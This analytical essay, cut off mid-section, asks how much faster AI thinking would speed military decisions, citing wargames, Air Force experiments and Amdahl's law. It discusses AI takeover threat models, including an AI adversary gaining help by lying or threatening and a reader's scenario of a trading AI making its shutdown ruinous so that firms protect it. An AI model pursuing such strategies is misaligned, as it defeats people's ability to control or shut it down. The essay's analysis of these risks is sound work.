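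Customers value speed. AI companies now sell the same models at several speeds, and SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* cites the strong demand for the faster versions as proof. Most of these buyers have people waiting for answers, so the price partly reflects the value of those people's time. A computer system outage is a closer parallel to conflict. OpenAI uses the Ultrafast version to read logs and suggest causes while a fault is still developing, and its engineers decide what to change.

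### Questions that thought alone cannot settle

A mathematician looking for a proof already has all the necessary information in the axioms and rules, and so does a chess player looking for the best move. On such problems, enough thought of the right kind will eventually find the answer, and thinking 10,000 times faster could turn a year's work into less than an hour's. Translating Bun was nearly as well suited to faster thinking, because the copies could get a missing fact by running a test.

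A commander usually lacks facts that reasoning can't supply. Suppose an enemy column could be on either of two roads, each equally likely, and a scout's report is right four times out of five. A commander with one report will be right at most 80% of the time, whether he thinks for a minute or a subjective year. A slower thinker who has three independent reports and simply follows the majority will be right more often, about 90% of the time.

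*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* extends this objection to new weapons and other technology. Developing them takes experiments as well as thought, because most of the systems involved are, according to the critique, too complicated to simulate on a computer. A fast mind can choose its experiments more carefully and waste fewer, but it still has to wait for the results.

The best reply is that people often have the facts and fail to use them, as the French did with their clues about the Ardennes. A staff with 10,000 hours to spare could have read every report, compared each with the others and listed what the Germans would have to do next if they were coming through the forest. It could also have worked out which single reconnaissance flight would show whether they were. In the months they had, the French could have done the same work at human speed.

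A slow side can prepare its answer in advance if it sees a question coming. *Superintelligence 5* points out that the American retail chain Target can respond to a shoplifter as quickly as one person can, because an employee is already there with instructions. Working out those instructions may have taken the company months or years. A fast adversary gains most from questions its opponent did not foresee, because the opponent can start thinking about them only once they arise.

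## Acting sooner and the cost in errors

When an unforeseen question arises, a faster thinker can act sooner with the same amount of thought, or act at the same time with more thought. Suppose a report comes in at nine and a human staff needs until noon to work out a response. An equally able staff that thinks 1,000 times faster could finish the same thinking 11 seconds after nine. Or it could work until noon and do 3,000 hours of thinking, the equivalent of about a year and a half of 40-hour weeks.

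Boyd's argument assumes that the faster side uses its speed to act sooner. The defender's orders come too late because the attacker has already moved on. If the attacker spent three more hours thinking, the defender would have that time to catch up. Much of the fear of AI assumes instead that the machine uses its speed to think more before it acts, checking its plan against hundreds of enemy replies.

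With a large enough speedup, a staff can act sooner than a human staff and still think for longer. If it thinks 1,000 times faster, it could do 83 hours of thinking between 9:00 and 9:05, far more than the human staff will manage by noon. But this works only if the nine o'clock report contains everything the staff needs to know.

### Evidence and thresholds

People who hurry make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Their standard account of it is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain how quickly and accurately people recognise things from memory. In the model, evidence for one of two answers accumulates until it reaches a threshold:

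dx = v dt + s dW

- x is the balance of evidence, which starts at zero.
- v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the true answer builds up.
- s is the amount of noise, and dW is a random step up or down.
- a is the threshold. The decision-maker chooses one answer when x reaches a and the other when it reaches −a.

The chance of a wrong answer is 1/(1 + e^(2av/s²)), and the average time to decide is (a/v) tanh(av/s²).

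Suppose a headquarters has to decide whether the main attack is coming from the north or the south. Let v and s both equal 1, with time measured in hours.

| Threshold, a | Average time to decide | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116 minutes | 1.8% |
| 1 | 46 minutes | 12% |
| 0.5 | 14 minutes | 27% |

Halving the threshold from 2 to 1 saves 70 minutes and makes errors more than six times as common.

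If the headquarters already has all the reports and spends its time comparing them, thinking 1,000 times faster raises both v and s² a thousandfold. Their ratio stays the same, so the error rate does too, and a decision that took 116 minutes takes seven seconds. But if the evidence comes from patrols that have to drive out and look, v and s do not change. At a threshold of 2, the fast staff waits the same 116 minutes on average as a human staff.

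Faster thinking still shortens the time spent digesting reports and writing orders. Suppose this work adds 20 minutes for a human staff and about a second for the fast staff. The fast staff can send its orders 20 minutes sooner with the same 1.8% error rate, or it can raise its threshold, spend those 20 minutes collecting more evidence and cut its error rate to 1.0%. Both advantages are real but small for a mind 1,000 times as fast. If the fast staff decided after only 14 minutes of reports, it would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

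A fast mind might also get more out of each report by comparing it with everything else it knows. If that doubled v, the average decision would take 60 minutes and errors would fall to 0.03%. That gain would be much larger, but the contents of the reports limit how far v can rise. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won*, a RAND report on AI in future wars similarly argues that information is the basic constraint on command, because forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not.

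An enemy can also reverse the drift. If decoys and false messages make v equal −1, a headquarters with a threshold of 1 will be wrong 88% of the time, and one with a threshold of 2 will be wrong 98% of the time. Waiting for more evidence reduces errors caused by noise, but it makes errors more likely when the evidence is consistently deceptive.

### Planning against the clock in Las Vegas

In 2025, the US Air Force compared plans by military crews with plans by software in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For the second experiment, that summer, six companies and a military team watched crews at work and had two weeks to develop software that matches weapons to targets. Crews working alone then competed against crews using the software.

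The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews produced three in about 16 minutes, but not all of the software's options would have worked. For instance, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

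Someone therefore has to check the options. At a minute each, checking ten would use up most of the time saved, and checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. An officer who needs only one good plan can stop at the first valid one. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, so she would check fewer than two on average and could finish in about a tenth of the crew's time, if a minute is enough to notice the cloud.

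In the third experiment, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel had to propose whole courses of action, such as how to reroute aircraft after an attack on their base. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the results but gives a validity score only for the best tool.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan a course of action |
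| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Valid plans, people | About the same as the software | 48% |
| Valid plans, software | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

The best tool in the third experiment beat people on both speed and accuracy. This is consistent with the trade-off, which applies to a single decision-maker choosing how long to take, because a more able decision-maker can be both faster and more accurate than a less able one. The software also did not have to wait for patrols, since both sides had received the relevant facts beforehand in about 20 pages of documents.

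Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the participants and given them problems outside their normal training. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance for its software. The organisers introduced the weather by hand, through events such as airfield closures, so the experiment may not have tested for mistakes like the one about cloud.

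Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process. If every step took people 19 minutes, automating this one would shorten the whole process by only about 7%. Automating the other steps too would save much more time, but errors could then pass unchecked from one step to the next.

### The dispute over automating the loop

Some military writers doubt that armies should want machine-speed decisions even if the machines work. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that a side can run through its loop so quickly that the loop loses its connection with the enemy's, and that the side might do better to wait until acting gives it the greatest advantage. He adds that people tend to rely on machines too readily, and that commanders who don't understand a system's limits may make bad decisions even with better sensors.

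In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) describe AI in economic terms as a cheap way to make predictions, but say a decision also needs data and judgement. In a passage reprinted on OODA Loop, a business website named after Boyd's cycle, they match orientation with prediction and the decide step with judgement. They argue that cheaper prediction makes good data and judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread expands the market for butter. An enemy will therefore try to corrupt the data and the judgement.

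The threshold in the drift-diffusion model is the amount of evidence required before acting, and setting it takes judgement. An air-defence crew may have a good estimate of the chance that an aircraft is a bomber rather than an airliner, but how sure they should be before firing depends on how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner or let a bomber through. Thinking faster helps work out the consequences of each mistake, but it doesn't settle how much those consequences matter.

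Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that machines lack the experience and intuition that people bring to orientation, and that they do well mainly at narrow tasks in stable settings. The second claim is outdated, since AI systems now handle projects as large and varied as the rewriting of Bun. His point about data has held up better. Hardly any records exist of how nuclear-armed states behave on the brink of war, so a system would have to learn from simulations, whose assumptions may be wrong.

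Johnson also doubts that armies can contain the risk by automating only small tactical decisions, because tactical decisions can have strategic consequences. For example, a patrol boat's split-second decision to fire may commit its government to a month-long crisis.

White thinks the change is already well under way. In his account, software first merges observing and orienting into one step, as when an F-35 combines its sensor feeds into a single picture on the pilot's visor. Then it forecasts what the enemy will do. Finally, the loop becomes a straight line that he calls "predict-act", in which a sufficiently confident forecast triggers the action. Such a system is meant to act before the opponent has moved, rather than to win by responding faster, as Boyd's pilot did.

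The loss of feedback may be the most serious drawback of this approach. A pilot who misreads a turn finds out within seconds. If a system destroys a missile launcher because it predicts a launch, there may never be evidence of whether the launch would have happened, so the system can make the same mistake for years while its record looks perfect.

White wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a murky crisis and accept less when missiles are already on their way. Varying the threshold this way is sensible up to a point, but a reader of his article objected that a confidence score reflects training data and assumptions about the enemy that people chose long before the crisis. If the enemy does something new, or feeds the system data that fits those assumptions, the system can report high confidence and still be wrong.

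### How two fast systems could start a war

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated systems on both sides escalate before people realise it has begun. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs drove American share prices down within minutes.

Suppose a drone strays towards a warship, and the ship's system turns on its targeting radar. A system on the drone's side classifies this as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The ship's system classifies the jamming as the attack itself and fires. If each of these three responses takes two seconds, the ship fires six seconds after the drone comes too close, while the officers on both sides are still reading the first alert. Each system may have followed reasonable rules, but nobody had tested the two sets of rules together.

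Making decisions faster also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm per 1,000 assessments. At one assessment an hour, it will give a false alarm about every six weeks, but at 1,000 an hour, it will give one every hour. The real increase would be smaller, because assessments made seconds apart use much of the same evidence. Still, a system that decides more often needs a lower error rate per decision to stay as safe as before.

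The best-known attempt to explore this danger is a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four had autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, has published Junichi Fukuda's account of the moves. Early on, Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, and China watched. Then a Chinese AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the blockade's purpose, and it failed.

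China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at both fleets. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory.

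Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND's summary attributes inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of the autonomous systems. Fukuda gives more weight to other causes. The Americans could not interpret the AI's blockade, and both sides found it easier to attack machines than people. Sinking the crewed submarine was a deliberate choice, made after Japan and the United States had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable.

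The game is therefore better evidence that machines can confuse signals between governments than that a war can start in seconds. It was also a single game, and other players might have behaved differently. RAND concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. Japan and the United States came closer to that arrangement than China did, and they lost the initiative as a result.

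### An adversary that can choose to wait

A defender of fast machines can reply that these failures belong to present systems. A more capable adversary would know about false alarms, decoys and runaway exchanges, and it could think fast without acting fast. It also would not need to skip the decide step, because at a speedup factor of 1,000, ten minutes of deliberation would take 0.6 seconds.

Some recent evidence suggests that escalation is not built into AI. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first test, and in the second, when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in the third test, which gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. By contrast, an earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical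 nuclear use in 95% of its simulations.

League and Dawson ran each test only a few times. Their players could also make any move, while Payne's chose from a menu, so the goal may not explain the whole difference. A real adversary would have goals, so the third test is closest to the case that worries people.

Waiting is also less safe when the opponent is another fast system. If each side fears that the other will strike first, both may strike early even though both would prefer to wait. Greater intelligence does not remove that incentive, but it might help them find a way to avoid striking, since a ten-second pause would give each of them nearly three hours of subjective time to search.

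A fast adversary fighting people can usually wait and still act in time, and waiting would remove many of the errors that come from haste. But then its opponents no longer face the rapid series of moves that Boyd thought would cause paralysis. While the adversary waits for better evidence, they can use those hours to send out patrols, move their reserves and tell subordinates what to do if an attack comes.

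## What thinking speed cannot hurry: movement, supply, experiments and institutions

A fast adversary may choose to wait for better evidence, but it must wait for trucks, fuel, test results or signatures. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how steps that must run one after another limit the gain from sharing work among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI. The law fits a decision cycle just as well, since these waits limit the gain from faster thinking.

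### Amdahl's law and the decision cycle

Let p be the share of the cycle spent thinking, and s the number of times faster the thinking becomes. The rest of the cycle, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the thinking now takes p/s. The whole cycle therefore speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a headquarters with a 24-hour cycle deliberates for 8 hours and spends the other 16 moving units, refuelling them and waiting for reports. Here p is one third, so even unlimited thinking speed would make the cycle only 1.5 times faster. If deliberation took up 95% of the 24 hours, only 72 minutes would remain for everything else, and the cycle could become at most 20 times faster.

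| Speedup of thinking | Cycle if thinking takes 8 of 24 hours | Cycle if thinking takes 95% of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 10 times | 16.8 hours (1.4 times faster) | 3.5 hours (6.9 times faster) |
| 1,000 times | 16.0 hours (1.5 times faster) | 1.2 hours (19.6 times faster) |
| Unlimited | 16.0 hours (1.5 times faster) | 1.2 hours (20 times faster) |

When thinking takes 8 hours of a 24-hour cycle, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold speedup. A staff whose software lets it think ten times faster takes only 48 minutes longer per cycle than a mind of unlimited speed. A purely human staff could match that mind by halving the other 16 hours, with more trucks or better roads.

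Mathematics is close to the 95% case, because a computer can hold the problem, the attempted solution and the check. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors found larger networks 192 times, improving 80 of the table's 126 entries. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, cautions that the records are incomplete and do not prove that AI caused the surge. That October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The slow part is now reviewing the results and working them into the rest of mathematics.

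At the other extreme, p can be tiny. *Superintelligence 6* gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05%.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another. A staff that plans tomorrow's attack while today's is still under way may already finish planning before the trucks get back, and in that case thinking faster would save no time.

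It also assumes that the job stays the same size. Liang mentions a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, by which extra capacity can go into doing more work in the same time. A fast headquarters could plan thirty operations at once, each with a 16-hour cycle. To the defender this would feel like a much higher tempo, but no single operation would finish sooner, and the headquarters would need enough trucks for all thirty.

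### Signals, convoys and ammunition

Signal delays last only a fraction of a second, so human opponents would never notice them, even though they would seem long to a fast mind. Waiting for reconnaissance is a more serious delay. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to reach a bridge 75 kilometres away, which is three weeks of subjective time at a speedup factor of 1,000. The adversary could shorten that wait by keeping drones in the air beforehand, but this would take more drones and fuel.

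Moving an army takes much longer. In Saudi Gazette's *EU states to have three days to allow troop transit* (2025), an EU commissioner says that moving troops and equipment across Europe from west to east takes months. Part of that time goes on paperwork, and the European Commission (2025) proposed giving governments at most three days to process a request to cross their territory, or six hours in an emergency. European Parliament's *MEPs in favour of facilitating military mobility* (2026) reports that committees backed the plans in June, seven months after the Commission proposed them. Even with instant permission, the army would still have to find railway wagons, load its tanks and travel.

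Supply limits how often a force can act as well as how soon. Air University's *Epic Fury* summarises papers by US Air Force officers on the 2026 campaign against Iran, during which American stocks of interceptor missiles ran down rapidly. In one paper, Rodrigues describes the part failures, transport delays and supply bottlenecks that the campaign exposed, and wants live supply data in the air operations centre so that commanders do not make plans their logistics cannot support. In another, Trask wants AI to help shorten the aircraft-assignment cycle to 12 hours for some low-altitude operations. A shorter cycle would make the supply problems more pressing, because aircraft waiting for parts would not be ready any sooner.

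Suppose a battery has 24 missiles and receives 12 more a day. If it fires one every five minutes, it will run out in about two hours. After that it can fire only 12 a day, whoever is in command. Over a month it can fire at most 384 missiles, or about 13 a day.

Quick decisions may still make a large difference during those first two hours. A fast side with full stocks has its greatest advantage at the start of a war, when its forces are in position and the next action requires only an order. It could win in that period, but if it doesn't, the rate at which supplies arrive will increasingly limit how fast it can fight.

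### Experiments and the argument against "thinkism"

New weapons, like new medicines, require tests. In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, attacks a scenario in which an AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and has self-assembling proteins two days later. Kelly wrote that "not much" would really happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

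He argues that people lack the data to cure ageing or cancer, and that reading everything already published will not supply it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations run faster than the things they imitate, but people still have to check them against the real thing, which runs at its own pace.

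Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, turned the same idea into a calculation. They imagined a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months were for biological processes, such as cell growth, that could not be sped up. Thinking 100 times faster would shorten the project to 12.2 months. If robots also did the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including the three months of biological processes.

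They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Nearly all thought that speedups of 100-fold in designing experiments and 25-fold in carrying them out were too optimistic. One said that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another was studying an effect that appeared three months after treatment, so laboratory robots could not have produced the result sooner than that.

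Kelly is right that results would not arrive overnight, but getting them ten times sooner would still give one side an enormous military advantage. An army that developed new weapons in four months while its opponent took three years could make several generations of equipment obsolete.

#### Ways to shorten the wait

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people often leave existing knowledge unused. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Protein folding, which Kelly used as an example, is a more recent case. AI can now predict the shapes of proteins very well, a task that once took long laboratory work for each one. This weakens Kelly's example, but the AI learned from shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

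The reply also suggests running experiments in parallel, and describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that an automated system completed 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. By hand, at half a day each, they would have taken almost a year. The system ran around the clock and handled 16 samples at a time, so most of the gain came from doing more at once. More robots would not shorten a single experiment that has to wait three days for a culture to grow.

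When the choice of each test depends on the result of the last, running them in parallel saves time but requires many more tests. Suppose an engineer needs four tests in a row, each taking two weeks and giving a yes or no that determines what to test next. Instead of waiting eight weeks, she could run every test she might need at the same time and have the answer in two. That would take 15 tests, because the first could lead to two different second tests, those to four third tests and those to eight fourth tests. Replacing a sequence of ten tests this way would take 1,023. A fast mind could reduce the number by working out which tests to leave out.

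Smaller equipment can be faster as well. *Think Twice* proposes replacing a weight dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. A fall of 56 metres takes 3.4 seconds and a fall of one millimetre about 0.014 seconds, so the small experiment is about 240 times faster. Changing the method can also shorten some waits. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that one automated materials laboratory cut the time for sintering, which fuses a powder with heat, to ten minutes from between two and six hours. But small versions do not always behave like large ones. An engineer who wants to know whether a full-sized jet engine will crack after 500 hours can learn something from a sliver of its metal, but will eventually have to run an engine.

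Simulation can eliminate many bad designs before anyone builds them. But DeBardeleben agrees with Kelly that a simulation needs real-world measurements to show where its predictions hold. Laboratories where AI chooses and runs one experiment after another also help, mainly when samples and procedures are standardised. They help much less with work that depends on a large facility or a rare event.

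It is hard to know in advance how much thinking can infer from a given set of facts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives evidence from a contest in forecasting world events, such as whether Russian forces would enter the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv by a certain date. The best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did at 100 days, so better thinking tripled how far ahead they could forecast. They also beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. But their accuracy improved greatly between the first and second years, and to improve they had to learn which forecasts had been wrong, which meant waiting for events that a thousandfold speedup in thinking would not make happen sooner.

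*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, which it credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. It guesses that innovation went three or four times faster than before the war. The list overstates what the war produced, since radar and jet engines were already working by 1939. Governments achieved the speedup by spending huge sums and assigning large numbers of scientists and workers, so it provides little evidence of what faster thinking alone would do.

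DeBardeleben considers the broader objection that capable AI should also make experiments easier to select and check, because both tasks require reasoning. He answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. *Scaling Science* (2026) likewise expects evaluation and physical feedback to become the main limit as AI produces hypotheses faster. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects formal and theoretical subjects to speed up first, and other fields to follow at rates that depend on how well they can remove the obstacles to testing.

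### Permits, money and consent

Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except carrying out the experiments as thinking, including ethics approval and publication. Most of that time is spent waiting in queues. They cite 17 weeks for peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before a journal accepts it, but each reviewer spends only about six hours on it per round. Two rounds would take 12 of the nearly 2,900 hours in those 17 weeks. Even a reviewer who thought infinitely fast would shorten the process by less than half a per cent, unless they also started on the paper sooner. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, for similar reasons.

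An adversary that wants to build a new missile factory legally also has to wait for permits. The EU has just shortened that wait for defence projects. Under new rules described in The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures* (2026), authorities normally have 42 working days, or about eight weeks, to decide on a permit. They can extend this to 102 working days in exceptional cases. If they miss the deadline, the permit counts as approved, so a slow office can no longer block a project indefinitely by failing to respond.

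Negotiators reached an informal deal on the rules on 10 June 2026, but the final vote came almost four months later, on 9 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). Faster thinking might have improved the draft but would not have brought the vote forward.

Liang treats human judgement as another limit of this kind. In his model, some decisions in a task are new to the AI, and a person has to make them. If those decisions take up one hour in ten of the original work, AI can make the whole task at most ten times faster. Physical waits and regulatory approval add further delay. The model assumes an AI that works for people and needs to know what they want. Liang says it does not cover an AI pursuing its own goals, which limits its use for analysing an adversary.

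Institutional procedures can slow down a hostile machine even though they exist for other reasons. The adversary may need a bank to move money, a landowner to sell a site, a union to accept night shifts or a government to authorise an attack, and any of them can refuse or stall. Even an army run largely by AI would belong to a state whose parliament controls the army's budget.

Institutions slow an adversary only where it needs their consent. An invading army can ignore building permits, and a fraudster can forge signatures. Institutions may even speed up an adversary that comes as a paying customer. The scenario that Kelly mocked relied on commercial laboratories filling an order and a courier delivering it in two days, much faster than an AI could have built its own laboratory. How much institutions will slow an adversary depends on whose help its plan requires and whether it could get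 that help by paying, lying or threatening.

### The morning of 11 September 2001

Procedures that slow an adversary can also leave the institutions that use them exposed if an attack is over before their members can meet. The time an institution needs to respond varies greatly, and on 11 September 2001 one organisation acted both quickly and slowly within an hour.

A timeline from the FAA, the US aviation authority, records that the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 and the second at about 9:03. One minute later, the air traffic control centre in Boston stopped all departures from its region. By 9:08, the FAA had banned take-offs across the country for flights to or through New York's airspace, and at 9:25 it stopped all civilian take-offs. A third plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37. At 9:45, the FAA ordered all aircraft in the air, more than 4,500 of them,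 to land at the nearest airport. By 12:15, the airspace over the 48 contiguous states was clear of commercial and private flights.

*Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an article for the US National Archives, calls the shutdown of American airspace on September 11, 2001, the first unplanned one. The government had had a plan for such an emergency since 1971, but AIN (2007), an aviation news service, reports that FAA officials were probably unaware of it and improvised. AIN also mentions observations of planes landing as late as 2:07 p.m. More ordinary preparation helped. Controllers were already talking to the aircraft, pilots were used to obeying them, and the controllers in Boston could halt their own departures without waiting for Washington.

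According to the FAA's times, 59 minutes passed between the first crash and the order to land, and the landings took another 150 minutes. If the order had gone out at 8:46, the skies would have cleared about 1.4 times as fast, close to the maximum speedup for the headquarters that deliberates for 8 hours in every 24. But nobody had grounds for such an order at 8:46, so people spent much of that first hour waiting for evidence as well as deciding.

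The shutdown was fast, but it came too late to stop the four hijacked planes. All four had taken off by 8:42, and the last crashed at 10:03, 77 minutes after the first. Grounding other flights could only guard against further hijackings.

Getting military help required a much longer chain of people. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* says the pilot was supposed to report a hijacking by radio or with a special code. Controllers would tell their supervisors, who would pass the news up through management to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort aircraft, and the command centre would then seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. Air traffic controllers contacted the military more directly that morning, but the FAA's timeline shows that regional air defence heard about the second plane at 9:15,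 12 minutes after it hit the tower.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* reports that the FAA and the air defence command had no effective means of communicating with each other. They also did not expect hijackers to turn off their transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft to controllers. Faster thinking by the people involved would have done little about either problem. A direct line would have helped, as would passing messages through fewer people.

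Passengers stopped one of the planes, United Airlines Flight 93. They fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. The passengers were already there and did not need anyone's approval to act.

The hijackers thought no faster than the people they attacked. They had prepared in advance and needed only 77 minutes, while the official procedure for hijackings assumed a different kind of hijacking and more time to respond.

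We can use Amdahl's law to compare the activities whose times have been measured or estimated. The peer-review figure assumes two rounds of review, and the office figure comes from the Cerebras test of GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode.

| Activity | Total time | Time spent thinking or deciding | Ceiling on speedup from faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of a scientific paper | 17 weeks | 12 hours | 1.004 times |
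| Closing US airspace, 2001 | 209 minutes | 59 minutes | 1.4 times |
| Imagined biomedical project | 36 months | 24 months | 3 times |
| Average project of eight biomedical researchers | 72 months | 52 months | 3.6 times |
| Legal, financial and engineering assignments done by AI | Varies | About 88.5% | About 8.7 times |

The ceilings for the biomedical projects are probably too high, because their thinking time includes the queues for approval and publication.

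### Whether organisations will set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI will. Kapoor and Narayanan had set out much of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative.

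Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may soon discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They still want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster and whether computers could do some of the testing. They value institutions as a source of stability but think many need serious reform.

If such reforms succeed, the limit that Amdahl's law places on overall speedup will rise for everyone. A country that approves factories in eight weeks can rearm faster, but so can a hostile company or an AI that has gained control of a company. The EU's automatic approvals help anyone who submits a complete application. A government that speeds up its procedures therefore has to decide which checks it can safely remove.

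Kapoor and colleagues call the opposing view technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), comes close to this view. It argues that once people automate a computational task, machines generally do it far better and faster than humans and on a far larger scale. Its examples include Go, which a program can practise millions of times inside a computer without waiting for anything. Clinical trials and railways do involve waiting, so the record in Go is weak evidence about them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, but even if that is true, it doesn't affect how long a clinical trial takes.

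A more damaging objection is that the bottleneck argument describes how society adopts AI, and an adversary does not need society to adopt anything. Hospitals and ministries change slowly because many people have to agree, but an attacker can look for a route that avoids these institutions. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* argued that an AI would need to excel in only one critical area, such as warfare or financial trading. He imagined a trading AI that arranged its investments so that shutting it down would ruin powerful firms. Those firms would then protect it, and institutions would slow the defenders.

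This objection is strong because measurements of typical projects overstate the delays facing an opponent that can choose its project. Amdahl's law still applies to the quickest route, but p may be much closer to 1 there. However, the objection does not show that a quick and decisive route exists. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds it plausible that an AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks, largely because nobody has shown that it must take longer. This lack of proof is a reason not to rule out the possibility, but it is a weak basis for estimating how likely it is.

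An adversary can also complete the slow steps before the conflict begins. It can spend several years stockpiling missiles, testing equipment, obtaining permits and moving forces into place. When it acts, most of its remaining decision cycle may be thinking, and its speed will then matter much more. But until then it has to buy, build and transport equipment and hire people, which others might notice, and defenders who notice have the same years to prepare.

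## The 2026 air campaign against Iran

Before the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it had finished most of the slow steps. Engineers had spent years building and testing a 30,000-pound bomb for deeply buried targets, and planners had decided how many each site needed. On the night of 21 June, seven B-2 bombers flew east from Missouri while a second group flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. The strikes took about 25 minutes. *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli's commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Iran's fighters never took off.

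The campaign that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 had much wider aims. On the first day they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the regime's own military force, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. Under US Air Force doctrine, quoted in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, striking many parts of an enemy's system at once may induce "paralysis or collapse". The opening attack was therefore close to a deliberate test of Boyd's idea, with AI speeding up the attackers' staff work.

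### What the AI tools shortened

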